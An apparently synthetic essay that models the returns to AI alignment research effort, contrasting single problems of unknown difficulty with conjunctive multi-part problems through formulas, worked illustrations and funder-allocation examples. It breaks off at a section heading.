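# Conjunctive subproblems and the returns to alignment research effort

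## One problem of unknown difficulty, and problems made of several parts

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as their builders and users intend. Governments, charities and AI companies have to decide how much effort to put into it, and researchers have to decide whether to join the field. Both decisions depend on what additional effort would achieve. In simple models, alignment is one problem of unknown difficulty, and each extra researcher adds a little less to the chance of success than the one before. That conclusion can change if alignment consists of several problems and success requires solving all of them. Such a problem is conjunctive, after the logician's term for statements joined by "and".

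### What alignment research tries to do, and how hard it may be

The word "alignment" has no single agreed meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from a common definition, under which an AI's goals, values and behaviours should match what its creators or operators intend. It adds that nobody yet understands what goals or values today's systems have, if any, so most research in practice aims only at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended."

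Developers widely use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer. This works up to a point, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pushing a model too hard towards human approval can make it deceptive or sycophantic. Some alignment research therefore repairs the side effects of earlier alignment research.

Nobody knows how much work it will take to solve alignment, and the uncertainty is far larger than a factor of two or three. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) placed the difficulty of building broadly safe advanced systems anywhere "from very easy to impossible". If it is very easy, the techniques of 2023 would already be close to sufficient, and if it is impossible, no technique would ever suffice and the right response would be not to build such systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved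 problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Hubinger argued that the evidence still had not ruled out a difficulty on the scale of the Apollo programme. People could still directly check what their models were doing then, and he expected the hard part to begin when they no longer could.

The comparison with Apollo comes from a scale drawn by Chris Olah, also of Anthropic. Its marks run from "trivial" through the steam engine, Apollo and the P versus NP problem (a famously hard question in theoretical computer science) to "impossible". In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Dearnaley (2026) tried to assign person-years to the marks, using AI models for most of the estimating. Making steam engines safe took roughly 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, spread over two centuries. Rocketry up to and including Apollo took about three and a half million. Dearnaley guesses that alignment lies between the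 two, a range of more than a hundredfold.

His figure for P versus NP is 6,000 to 60,000 person-years, close to his figure for steam engines. He concludes that past Apollo, the scale measures how badly a problem needs a new idea that extra money and people cannot easily produce, rather than how much labour it needs. Any model that measures difficulty only in effort leaves out this need for new ideas.

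Even the effort already spent is uncertain. Dearnaley's combined estimates of alignment and safety work to date range from 3,600 to 27,000 person-years. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) counted about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety, with the number growing by 21% a year. A commenter argued from the pattern of McAleese's earlier revisions that the count was probably too low by 50 to 100%. If the field stayed at the size McAleese counted, it would do 1,000 researcher-years of work in twenty months.

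Researchers who look at the same systems also disagree about how much work is left. Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* quoted Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had left his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, and Jan Leike of Anthropic, who thought the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. David Dalrymple, of a British government research agency, had just cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Others doubt that alignment can ever be finished. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use, though some alignment problems may be solvable.

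### A model for one problem of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, proposed a way to reason about one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, where nobody knows the required effort even to an order of magnitude. By contrast, anyone who has timed themselves proofreading a few pages of a long book can predict how long the rest will take.

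His model gives each problem a threshold of effort, which he calls its difficulty. Researchers solve the problem completely once they have spent that much effort, and make no partial progress before then. Nobody knows the threshold beforehand, so a planner has only a probability of success, which rises with effort. The problem's success curve is the graph of that probability against effort.

As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt counts a person as deeply unsure about a problem's difficulty if they give no tenfold range, from X to 10X, more than about a 30% chance of containing it. On a logarithmic scale, such beliefs form a broad, low hump, which he approximates with a flat-topped box. This makes the distribution log-uniform, so every doubling within the range is equally likely to contain the true difficulty. He admits that the box is crude, but in his example it is never off by much more than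 a factor of two over the central range.

If *a* is the lowest plausible difficulty and *b* the highest, then for any effort *z* between them

chance of success by effort *z* = ln(*z*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The top of the fraction measures how far the work has come on the logarithmic scale, and the bottom measures the width of the whole box.

Suppose, for illustration, that a problem's difficulty lies somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, with 25% of the probability in each of the four factors of ten, so it passes the 30% test. The range covers about 13.3 doublings, so each doubling of effort adds 1/13.3, or about 7.5 percentage points, to the chance of success. An effort of 1,000 researcher-years is halfway along the logarithmic scale and gives a 50% chance of success.

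An extra researcher-year raises the chance of success by about the slope of the curve, 1/(*z* ln(*b*/*a*)). Since *a* and *b* are constant, this gain is proportional to 1/*z*. In the illustration, the gains are as follows.

| Effort already spent (researcher-years) | Chance of success | Gain from one more researcher-year | Gain from doubling the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 0.11 points | 7.5 points |
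| 1,000 | 50% | 0.011 points | 7.5 points |
| 10,000 | 75% | 0.0011 points | 7.5 points |

Each doubling of effort adds the same 7.5 points, but it takes more work as the total grows, from 100 researcher-years at the top of the table to 10,000 at the bottom. Returns per unit of effort therefore fall tenfold from each row to the next. Economists and philosophers call this pattern logarithmic returns.

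A commenter on the forum post *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* applied this reasoning to alignment when objecting to a calculation that divided the field's whole chance of success by its headcount. The commenter wrote that the chance with 500 people seems "a lot more than half" the chance with 1,000. The same holds in the illustration, where 500 researcher-years give a 42.5% chance and 1,000 give 50%, so the first 500 contribute more than five times as much as the second 500.

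The 1/*z* result does not depend much on the box. Cotton-Barratt also considers someone who has no idea of the problem's scale. After *z* units of failed effort, that person's beliefs about its difficulty follow a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail towards very high difficulties, and the chance that the next unit succeeds is again a constant divided by *z*.

Failure does change the constant. If 1,000 researcher-years have passed without a solution, and researchers would have recognised one, the difficulty must exceed 1,000. The lower half of the box drops out, the upper half becomes twice as probable, and the next doubling is worth 15 points instead of 7.5. Taken literally, this means that the next doubling becomes more likely to succeed with every failure, until success is certain at 100,000, which is absurd for a problem that may have no solution. When a reader raised this in the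 comments on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt replied that the value of the work should be multiplied by the chance that the problem is solvable. If the illustrative problem has a 20% chance of being impossible, a doubling at the outset is worth 6 points. After 1,000 researcher-years without a solution, the chance of impossibility rises to one third, and the next doubling is worth 10 points.

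The model has mattered well beyond its original setting because it is useful even when a problem's difficulty is poorly known. In a follow-up essay on cost-effectiveness, Cotton-Barratt writes the value of extra work as *kB*/*z*, where *B* is the benefit of a solution, *z* the effort so far and *k* a measure of how tractable the problem is. *B*, *z* and *k* correspond to scale, neglectedness and tractability, which the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours use to compare causes informally. The upper limit on the effort the problem might need affects *k* only through a logarithm. After 1,000 researcher-years of work, raising that limit from 100,000 to 10 million only halves *k*.

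*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) argues that if a typical problem yields a 10% chance of success per doubling of resources, a problem ten times less tractable needs ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, to reach the same 10%. Few solvable problems are that hard to make progress on, so the number of people already working on a problem usually matters more to a funder than a guess about its difficulty. This result is convenient for alignment, where such guesses are so poor, but it assumes that one threshold describes the whole problem.

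### Conjunctive, disjunctive and additive problems

Most large problems have parts, and the worth of a solved part depends on how the parts combine.

In a conjunctive problem, people succeed only if they solve every part. A car will start only if the battery has charge, the tank has fuel and the starter motor turns, so filling the tank doesn't get the car started if the battery is flat. In a disjunctive problem, any one of several routes is enough. Someone locked out of the house can look for the spare key, phone a relative who has another or call a locksmith, and needs only one of these to work. An additive problem is a collection in which each solution has value regardless of the rest. In household repairs, for example, fixing a dripping tap is worthwhile even if the gate still sticks.

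Cotton-Barratt's first essay includes a conjunctive problem and a disjunctive one, though not under those names, among the cases where he expects his model to fail. In the conjunctive case, a project combines a task of radically unknown difficulty with a routine task known to need 1,000 units of work. The project's total difficulty is therefore at least 1,000, and much of the probability may be concentrated just above that.

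The illustrative problem adds only one requirement of known size to the unknown task, but that is enough to make returns per doubling far from constant. Since the routine part alone takes 1,000 researcher-years, doubling total effort from 500 to 1,000 adds nothing to the chance of success. Doubling it again to 2,000 leaves 1,000 for the unknown part and raises the chance from zero to 50%. The next doubling, to 4,000, adds only about 12 points.

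In the disjunctive case, a slow, repetitive method is certain to work after 100,000 units of effort, and a quicker method may exist. Returns are then roughly logarithmic while people search for the quicker method, with a spike at 100,000 units, when the slow one finishes.

### Why a field of many problems is the additive case

Cotton-Barratt's second argument for logarithmic returns applies to a whole area containing many different problems, such as a research field, rather than to a single problem made of several parts. Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem in the area has "its own benefit", that difficulties spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable, and that no single discovery dwarfs the others.

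The argument assumes that researchers solve the easiest problems first. There are about as many problems with difficulties near 1,000 as near 100, and solving the harder group yields roughly the same total benefit but takes ten times as much effort. Each tenfold increase in effort therefore adds about as much benefit as the previous one, and the same is true of each doubling. The actual returns are logarithmic, not just the returns expected by someone who doesn't know where a threshold lies.

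Cotton-Barratt checks how much this result depends on the order of work. The best order is by ratio of benefit to cost, and it also gives logarithmic returns in the central range. People who know nothing about the problems would work on all of them at once with equal effort. In one example of this case, 100 problems have equal benefits, the easiest has difficulty 1, and each of the others is 5% harder than the one before. Researchers solve 58 problems with 1,000 units of effort and 81 with 2,000. Between those two points, the return on an extra unit falls by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it. With 200 problems, whose difficulties span more orders of magnitude, the factor is 1.9.

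The argument depends on each problem having "its own benefit", which makes the field an additive problem. If the same 100 problems, with the same difficulties and the same even division of effort, yield a benefit only when researchers have solved all 100, then the 58 solutions at 1,000 units and the 81 at 2,000 are worth nothing. The entire benefit arrives with the last and hardest problem. Changing only the rule for combining the problems has removed the logarithmic pattern.

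The supporting data have the same limitation. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) draws on drug approvals, experience curves (the fall in an industry's costs as it gains practice), quality of life and the history of research progress. A new medicine helps its patients whether or not regulators approve the next one. Good agreement with the law in drug approvals is therefore evidence about additive problems, but it is very weak evidence about what would happen if every drug had to work before any patient benefited.

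### When one part carries most of the difficulty

In the first essay, Cotton-Barratt briefly considers single questions that break up into smaller ones. He says the difficulty of the first few sub-questions will usually be a poor guide to the difficulty of the whole. It may also be that "one of the sub-questions carries essentially all of the difficulty", in which case progress on the others hardly helps.

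A problem with several parts behaves much like a single problem when one part is much harder than the rest, which may be fairly common. Take two parts, each with a difficulty between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years as in the illustration, and suppose the two difficulties are independent. There is then a 56% chance that one part is at least ten times as hard as the other, in which case the harder part accounts for more than nine tenths of the work.

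A planner, unlike a historian, has to divide effort before knowing which part will turn out to be the hard one. A sensible planner therefore works on both, and some of the effort will go to a part that needed much less. The planner can't skip the easy part either, because success requires both. The remark describes how difficulty is likely to be distributed among the parts, but not how the chance of solving all of them grows with effort.

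Someone can apply the log-uniform box to alignment as a whole, which gives logarithmic returns to effort whatever the parts look like. Someone who feels equally ignorant about each of the separate problems that alignment seems to contain can instead apply a box to each one. This is a different belief about the world, and it does not give logarithmic returns for the whole if alignment is conjunctive, meaning that researchers need all the parts. Most calculations about the value of alignment research have applied the box to the whole, often without saying so.

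## How multiplying chances of success produces increasing returns

If each part of a conjunctive problem has its own log-uniform box and the parts are independent, the chance of solving all of them is the product of the chances of solving each one. Independent here means that learning whether one part is solved doesn't change the odds of solving the others. Researchers with a 50% chance of solving each of two parts have a 25% chance of solving both. Multiplying also changes the shape of the success curve. The curve for one part rises fastest at the start and then flattens, but the curve for all the parts together starts almost flat, steepens for a while, and then flattens.

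### Two parts

Suppose researchers raise the chance of solving each of two parts from zero in steps of ten percentage points. When both chances are 10%, the chance of solving both parts is 1%. At 20% it is 4%, at 30% it is 9%, and the last step, from 90% to 100%, raises it from 81% to 100%. These equal steps add 1, 3, 5 and eventually 19 points to the chance of solving both parts.

The gains grow because progress on one part helps only if the other part also succeeds. Early on, most of the progress is wasted because the other part will probably fail, but this changes as the other part becomes nearly certain to succeed. If each solution had value on its own, say half the total benefit, every step would add the same 10%.

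But each ten-point step takes more work than the one before, about two and a half times as much if each part's difficulty lies between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, as in the earlier illustration.

| Chance of solving each part | Total effort on both parts (researcher-years) | Chance of solving both | Points gained in this step per 100 researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 1% | 2.0 |
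| 20% | 126 | 4% | 3.9 |
| 30% | 317 | 9% | 2.6 |
| 40% | 796 | 16% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 25% | 0.7 |

The gain from each step grows from 1 to 3 to 5 percentage points. At first it grows faster than the number of researcher-years each step takes, so the second step yields about twice as much per researcher-year as the first. After that, the researcher-years grow faster than the gain, and the fifth step yields less than a fifth as much per researcher-year as the second. A two-part problem therefore has increasing returns, but in this example they end before the chance of success reaches 4%.

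### The formula for any number of parts

Let *n* be the number of parts and *X* the total effort, which a planner splits evenly, as is natural when all the parts look alike beforehand. Each part receives *u* = *X*/*n*. If *F*(*u*) is the success curve for one part, the chance of solving them all is

*P*(*X*) = *F*(*X*/*n*)ⁿ

Economists have used the same multiplication to model production. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his model after the part that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, one of thousands of components. In the model, a product requires *n* tasks, each worker has some probability of doing a task properly, and mistakes are independent, so expected output is proportional to the product of those probabilities. In a ten-task process, raising every worker's reliability from 90% to 95% raises expected output by 72%. The model therefore has "increasing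 returns to the skill of the workforce taken as a whole". A firm also gains most from a better worker in one task when its other workers are already good, so Kremer expects skilled people to end up working together.

His result concerns skill, and he assumes that a firm cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. Research planners can usually raise the chance of success by adding people, but each added person helps less than the last. Increasing returns to the chances of success therefore need not mean increasing returns to effort. Whether they do depends on how quickly *F* flattens.

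Davidson also multiplies chances of success in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which forecasts when researchers will build artificial general intelligence, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. His main model treats this as one goal. In an extension, he requires researchers to reach several goals, each with its own probability distribution. This mainly lowers the chance of success in the first decades, which corresponds to the flat start of the product curve. The extension hardly changes his forecast for the years up to 2036, because it leaves open how many of the goals researchers had already reached by 2020.

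### Where increasing returns end

To find how long the curve steepens, consider what one small extra unit of effort does. Each part gets 1/*n* of it, so each part's chance rises by *f*(*u*)/*n*, where *f* is the slope of *F*. That rise helps only if the other *n* − 1 parts all succeed, which has probability *F*ⁿ⁻¹. Adding up over the *n* parts cancels the 1/*n*, and the gain from the extra unit is

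*P*′(*X*) = *F*(*u*)ⁿ⁻¹ × *f*(*u*)

As effort grows, *F*ⁿ⁻¹ rises, because the other parts become more likely to succeed. Meanwhile *f* usually falls, because each part gets harder to improve. The gain per unit keeps rising as long as the first effect is proportionally faster than the second, that is, while

(*n* − 1) *f*/*F* > −*f*′/*f*

where *f*′ is the rate at which the slope itself changes. The left side is the proportional growth of *F*ⁿ⁻¹ and the right side is the proportional decline of *f*. The effort at which the two sides become equal is the turning point. With one part the left side is zero, so a single problem whose curve flattens from the start never has increasing returns. If the curve does not flatten at all, the right side is zero, and any problem with two or more parts has increasing returns until success is certain.

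For a log-uniform difficulty between *a* and *b*, the slope *f* is 1/(*u* ln(*b*/*a*)), so the right side is simply 1/*u*. The left side is (*n* − 1)/(*u* ln(*u*/*a*)). The condition then reduces to ln(*u*/*a*) < *n* − 1, and the turning point comes when each part has received *a*eⁿ⁻¹ units of effort. At that moment each part's chance of being solved is

(*n* − 1) / ln(*b*/*a*)

In the illustration ln(*b*/*a*) is 9.21, which gives the following turning points.

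| Number of parts | Total effort at the turning point (researcher-years) | Chance of solving each part | Chance of solving all parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 222 | 22% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 2,730 | 43% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 810,000 | 98% | 79% |

The roughly 600 full-time technical safety researchers that McAleese counted would do 54 researcher-years of work in about a month and 2,730 in four and a half years, but would need more than 1,300 years to do 810,000. With two, three or five parts, then, returns diminish over almost the whole climb from a 1% or 2% chance of success to certainty. A planner who thinks a problem has this many parts and that the chance of success is already 10% should expect each further unit of work to add less than the last, as with a single problem.

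For a given number of parts, the effort at the turning point depends on the lowest plausible difficulty, not on the upper limit *b*. If the lowest difficulty were 1 researcher-year instead of 10, every turning point in the table would come after a tenth of the effort. Raising *b* from 100,000 to 10 million researcher-years leaves the two-part turning point at 54 researcher-years and only lowers the chance of success there. Each additional part multiplies the effort per part at the turning point by e, about 2.7.

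### Wide and narrow uncertainty

The turning point always comes at *n* − 1 on the ln(*u*/*a*) scale, so it falls a smaller fraction of the way through a wider box. If someone is unsure about difficulty across six factors of ten, effort has covered very little of the range by then. If they know the difficulty to within a factor of ten, effort has covered much of the range, and they still expect increasing returns when the chance of success is already quite high. These are the chances of solving all the parts at the turning point.

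| Highest difficulty relative to lowest | 2 parts | 3 parts | 5 parts | 10 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 19% | 66% | increasing to the end | increasing to the end |
| 100 times | 4.7% | 8.2% | 49% | increasing to the end |
| 10,000 times | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 79% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

"Increasing to the end" applies whenever *n* − 1 is larger than ln(*b*/*a*). In the illustration that takes eleven parts.

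When nobody knows even the order of magnitude of a part's difficulty, early effort raises the chance of success quickly, because the part may turn out to be easy. Each further ten-percentage-point gain then takes so much more effort that multiplying the parts' chances soon stops producing increasing returns. When the uncertainty is narrow, success on each part is nearly impossible below a certain level of effort and becomes likely soon after that level is reached. All the parts therefore become likely to succeed at about the same time, and the gain for the whole is concentrated near the end.

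The table's largest entries are somewhat suspect because they depend on the box's sharp upper edge. At the ten-part turning point, each part has a 98% chance of success, and under the box the remaining 2% must arrive by 100,000 researcher-years. A bell curve on the same logarithmic scale, with the same median of 1,000 researcher-years and the same standard deviation, has no such limit. Replacing the box with this curve moves the turning point only from 1.2% to 2% for two parts and from 1.5% to about 5.5% for five parts, but lowers it from 79% to 8% for ten parts. Even with a hundred parts, it is only about 14%.

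So the 79% is mostly an effect of the box-shaped distribution. The safer reading is that when uncertainty about each part is wide, returns increase only while the chance of success is low, whether there are two parts or ten. Adding parts reliably makes that period much longer. With the bell curve, ten parts reach their turning point, at an 8% chance of success, only after about 77,000 researcher-years.

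A very different picture comes from assuming a constant success rate, under which every unit of effort has the same chance of solving a part, however much work has already failed. This suits a search by trial and error where the searchers know how rare the solutions are. If effort is measured in multiples of the average amount needed, the success curve for one part is

*F*(*u*) = 1 − e⁻ᵘ

The right side of the condition is now exactly 1, and the turning point comes when each part's chance reaches 1 − 1/*n*. The chance of solving every part is then

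(1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ

which is 25% for two parts, 30% for three, 33% for five and 35% for ten, and rises towards 1/e, or 37%, as the number of parts grows. Two parts under a constant rate therefore have increasing returns up to 25%, while the same two parts with the box have them only up to 1.2%.

Assuming a constant rate of success implies being fairly sure how hard each part is. Leaving out the luckiest and unluckiest tenths of cases, the effort a part needs varies by a factor of about 22 under a constant rate, compared with nearly 1,600 in the box from 10 to 100,000. Which curve fits alignment depends on whether researchers know roughly how hard each part is but not when they will get lucky, or don't know how hard it is at all. Published guesses about alignment's difficulty vary widely, which suggests that they don't know.

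### Returns per doubling

Funders often think in doublings of a field, and with several parts the two ways of counting come apart. For one log-uniform problem a doubling adds the same number of points wherever it starts. For *n* parts, the gain per proportional increase in effort is the gain per unit times *X*, which works out as

*X* × *P*′(*X*) = (*n* / ln(*b*/*a*)) × *F*(*u*)ⁿ⁻¹

The first factor is constant, and *F* rises with effort from *a* to *b*. Each doubling of effort in that range therefore adds more than the previous one, long after the gain per researcher-year has begun to fall. In the illustration, each doubling raises the chance of solving everything by the following numbers of percentage points.

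| Effort per part before the doubling (researcher-years) | 1 part | 2 parts | 5 parts | 10 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 0.27 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 7.5 | 11.9 | 14.5 | 9.0 |

As a five-part effort grows from 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years per part, the gain in the overall chance of success from doubling it grows more than fourfold. Doubling also takes ten times as many researcher-years, so each one adds less than half as much as before. This steady rise in the gain per doubling also depends on the box having no tail. With the bell curve, the gain rises only until the overall chance of success is a little under one half, and then declines.

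This matters for a rule of thumb in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, by Thomas Kwa. The rule is that tractability, the expected gain from doubling the work on a problem, seldom differs much between problems. When a reader asked whether this assumed the conclusion, the reply was that it instead assumed that tractability "doesn't change much with neglectedness". In a conjunctive problem, tractability changes greatly with neglectedness. The ten-part problem has a tractability of about 0.001 points when each part has received 100 researcher-years and 54 points in the last doubling before certainty, a more than 40,000-fold difference that depends only on how much work people have already done.

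A second argument from the discussion of Kwa's post pushes back against such extreme figures. If a student has spent 100 hours on a problem of unknown difficulty without solving it, the argument runs, the chance that the next 100 hours will solve it is probably above 1%, since there might be a trick. Going below even 3% takes a strong sign that the problem is hard. Anyone who agrees should hesitate before putting a separate wide box on each of ten independent parts, because those boxes imply a chance of about one in 80,000 that the next doubling of effort will succeed at 100 researcher-years per part. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that the estimate could reasonably go below 1% for a student who had already tried every method they knew and could not learn new ones.

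The disagreement is partly about whether to put the box on the whole problem or on each part. Neither choice is more modest, because putting it on the whole implies that the parts are easier than they look or linked in some way, while putting it on each part implies the tiny early chances above.

### Average returns and the small funder

The turning point concerns the next unit of effort. A funder deciding whether to start something at all also cares about the average return, the chance of success divided by the total effort behind it. On a curve with increasing returns the average goes on rising after the turning point, because each new unit, though worth less than the one before it, is still worth more than the average so far. It peaks when the two are equal, which is where *X* × *P*′(*X*) = *P*(*X*). For log-uniform parts that happens when each part's chance equals

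*n* / ln(*b*/*a*)

The average return peaks when each part's chance of success is 1/ln(*b*/*a*) higher than at the turning point, which takes e times as much effort. In the illustration, the peak comes at 148 researcher-years for two parts, with a 4.7% chance of solving the whole problem, at 603 for three parts, with a 3.5% chance, and at 7,400 for five parts, with a 4.7% chance. For ten parts, the formula gives a chance above 100% at the peak, so the average keeps rising until the problem is certain to be solved, at one million researcher-years. Under a constant success rate, the two-part average peaks much later, at a 51% chance of success.

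Suppose three funders can each pay for 50 researcher-years, and each wants to back a different two-part problem of this kind. If they act separately, each problem has a 1.0% chance of being solved, so together they expect 0.03 solutions. If they draw lots and put all 150 researcher-years into the winner's problem, they expect 0.048, about 60% more. Donors sometimes arrange such lotteries to turn a small budget into a small chance of a budget large enough to be efficient. If each funder can pay for 1,000 researcher-years, it is better to fund all three problems. That gives 0.54 expected solutions, compared with 0.30 from concentrating on one, because each funder alone is already well past the peak in the chance of success per researcher-year.

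For a small funder joining a field where others already work, returns depend on the field's total effort, whoever pays for it, so none of this applies directly. If that total is below the turning point, a larger contribution is worth more per unit than a small one, and it makes sense to pool money with people who would otherwise spend it elsewhere. The best combined addition brings the total to somewhere between the turning point and the level where the average return peaks. If the total is already past the turning point, the first unit a newcomer adds is the most valuable, and there is no benefit from a lottery.

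If the problem in the illustration has five parts, and only work that bears on them counts, the field passes the turning point at 2,730 researcher-years. That is below the lowest of Dearnaley's estimates of alignment and safety work to date. On these illustrative assumptions, a small funder need not worry that a modest grant is too small to matter. With ten parts, the field would be far below the turning point by any of the estimates. So whether a small grant is the best use of money or nearly the worst depends on the number of parts and how independent they are.

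### When a part may be impossible

For a single problem, Cotton-Barratt advised multiplying its value by the chance that a solution exists. When a problem has several parts, the same adjustment applies to each. If every part has an independent 20% chance of being impossible, the success curve for one part becomes 0.8 × *F*, and the chance of solving all *n* becomes 0.8ⁿ × *F*ⁿ. The factor 0.8ⁿ is 64% for two parts, 33% for five and 11% for ten.

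A constant factor changes only the height of the curve. It shrinks *F*, *f* and *f*′ in the same proportion, so the condition for increasing returns gives the same turning point, and the average return peaks at the same effort as before. With ten parts in the box, the turning point stays at 810,000 researcher-years, but the chance of success there drops from 79% to 8.5%.

The chance that some part of alignment is impossible matters a lot to a funder deciding whether to fund alignment or something else, but it doesn't affect whether the next unit of effort is worth more or less than the last. This holds only while the chance of impossibility is fixed, and years of failed work on a part raise that chance, as they would for a single problem.

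### Other sources of increasing returns

People who work on AI risk often say they are on the flat bottom of an S-shaped curve, and multiplying chances of success is only one way to get such a curve.

The simplest alternative source of increasing returns is a known minimum cost, like that of the routine task in Cotton-Barratt's conjunctive example. A commenter on Kwa's post gave the example of Covid-19 vaccines. Before anyone had spent anything on finding and distributing one, it was obvious that going from $1 million to $2 million would achieve almost nothing, because neither sum could get a vaccine to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion could achieve a lot. Returns are highest immediately after the minimum, rather than building up gradually as they do with a product of wide boxes. The planner also knows about the minimum in advance, whereas the flat start of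 a product curve comes entirely from ignorance about the parts.

The same commenter pointed out that early money can still be valuable if it attracts later money. This did not apply to vaccines, because large sums were coming anyway. But in a field that depends on early results to attract funders, the flat start of the curve understates what the first researchers contribute.

A neglected problem can also require a minimum amount of spending before it yields returns. Another commenter had considered adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors, but gave up because there seemed to be no organisations working on it to fund. Someone has to build the institutions before further spending can do anything. Kwa also lists problems that nobody has a plan for solving, such as teleportation, where the sensible first step may be to work on a different branch of physics. Missing institutions and missing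 plans can both make early returns low, even for a problem with a single part.

The phrase "logistic success curve" comes from *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Amber, a character in the dialogue, wants to help a start-up that is building trading drones and whose boss does not take security seriously. She thinks a bit of advice might raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. Coral, a security expert, replies that for such projects "the distances are measured in multiplicative odds, not additive percentage points". If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that improves them fivefold leaves them at 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success still rounds to 0%. For a project with a 15% chance, she says, it can make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%. The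 same fivefold improvement would raise that project's chance to 47%.

Coral claims that each improvement to a project multiplies its odds of success by some factor, and this argument doesn't require the project to have several parts. Whether it implies increasing returns to effort depends on how much effort each multiplication takes, which the dialogue leaves open. If every researcher-year multiplies the odds by the same factor, the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve, and returns per researcher-year increase until the chance of success reaches 50%. Returns would then increase over a far longer stretch than they would for a project with two or five independent parts of very uncertain difficulty.

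But if research has to double each time to achieve the same improvement, the chance of success follows an S-curve in the logarithm of effort. When each doubling of effort doubles the odds, the chance of success is *X*/(*X* + *c*), where *c* is the effort that gives even odds, and returns diminish from the first unit. When each doubling quadruples the odds, returns increase up to a 25% chance and diminish after that. So even if alignment sits at the bottom of a logistic curve, with a tiny chance of success, small contributions there aren't necessarily worth less than they would be further up. If the odds grow in proportion to effort, an extra researcher adds the most at the bottom of the curve.

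## Dividing effort among the parts

An even split of effort makes sense when all the parts look alike beforehand. Usually some look harder than others, so a planner has to decide how much to give each. Suppose the planner allocates the whole budget at the start and cannot move it later, as with long grants or teams that take years to train.

### The rule when every part is necessary

If the parts receive *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the chance of solving them all is *F*₁(*x*₁) × *F*₂(*x*₂) × …, with a separate success curve for each part. One more unit of effort on a part raises that part's chance by the slope *f*, which is a proportional gain of *f*/*F*. Because the overall chance is a product, it grows by the same proportion. If one more unit would improve part 1's chance by 2% of its present value and part 2's by only 1%, moving a unit from part 2 to part 1 improves the overall chance by about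 1%. The planner can keep gaining from such moves until

*f*₁/*F*₁ = *f*₂/*F*₂ = …

This rule usually gives lower priority to a part that already has a good chance of success. Its curve has flattened, so *f* is low. *F* is also high, so any given gain is a smaller proportion of it.

If a part's difficulty is log-uniform between *a* and *b*, *f* and *F* both have ln(*b*/*a*) in the denominator. This term cancels in *f*/*F*, so the proportional gain is 1/(*x* ln(*x*/*a*)). The best split therefore makes *x* ln(*x*/*a*) the same for every part.

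The upper limit *b* drops out, so two parts with the same lowest difficulty should get the same effort, even if one has an upper limit a thousand times higher. This is because raising *b* multiplies a part's chance of success by a constant that doesn't depend on how the budget is divided. The chance that a part is impossible drops out for the same reason. The lowest difficulty *a* does affect the split. A higher *a* makes ln(*x*/*a*) smaller, so *x* has to be larger, and in this sense harder parts get more effort.

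### Two parts, one ten times harder

Suppose part A has a difficulty between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, as in the earlier illustration, part B has a difficulty between 100 and 1,000,000, and the budget is 10,000 researcher-years. The rule gives about 4,050 to A and 5,950 to B. Part A then has a 65% chance of success and part B a 44% chance, so the chance of solving both is 28.9%.

| Effort on A | Effort on B | Chance of solving both |
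|---|---|---|
| 4,050 | 5,950 | 28.9% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 28.7% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 24.4% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 18.5% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0% |

Part B is ten times harder than part A, but splitting effort evenly lowers the chance of success by only 0.2 percentage points compared with the best split. Any split that gives A between 1,500 and 7,000 researcher-years achieves at least 26%. A planner can therefore divide effort fairly well without knowing precisely how hard each part is, as long as neither part gets far too little. Raising B's upper limit from 1 million to 100 million researcher-years would lower the best achievable chance of success from 28.9% to 19.3% without changing the best split.

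The split needs more care when the budget is small.

| Total budget | Best split between A and B | Chance with the best split | Chance with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 45 and 155 | 0.8% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 350 and 650 | 7.8% | 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 4,050 and 5,950 | 28.9% | 28.7% |
| 100,000 | 43,100 and 56,900 | 62.6% | 62.4% |

With 200 researcher-years, an even split gives B exactly its minimum, where its chance of success is still zero, so the work on A is wasted too. As the budget grows, the minimums matter less and the best split moves towards an even one.

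### The rule when one route is enough

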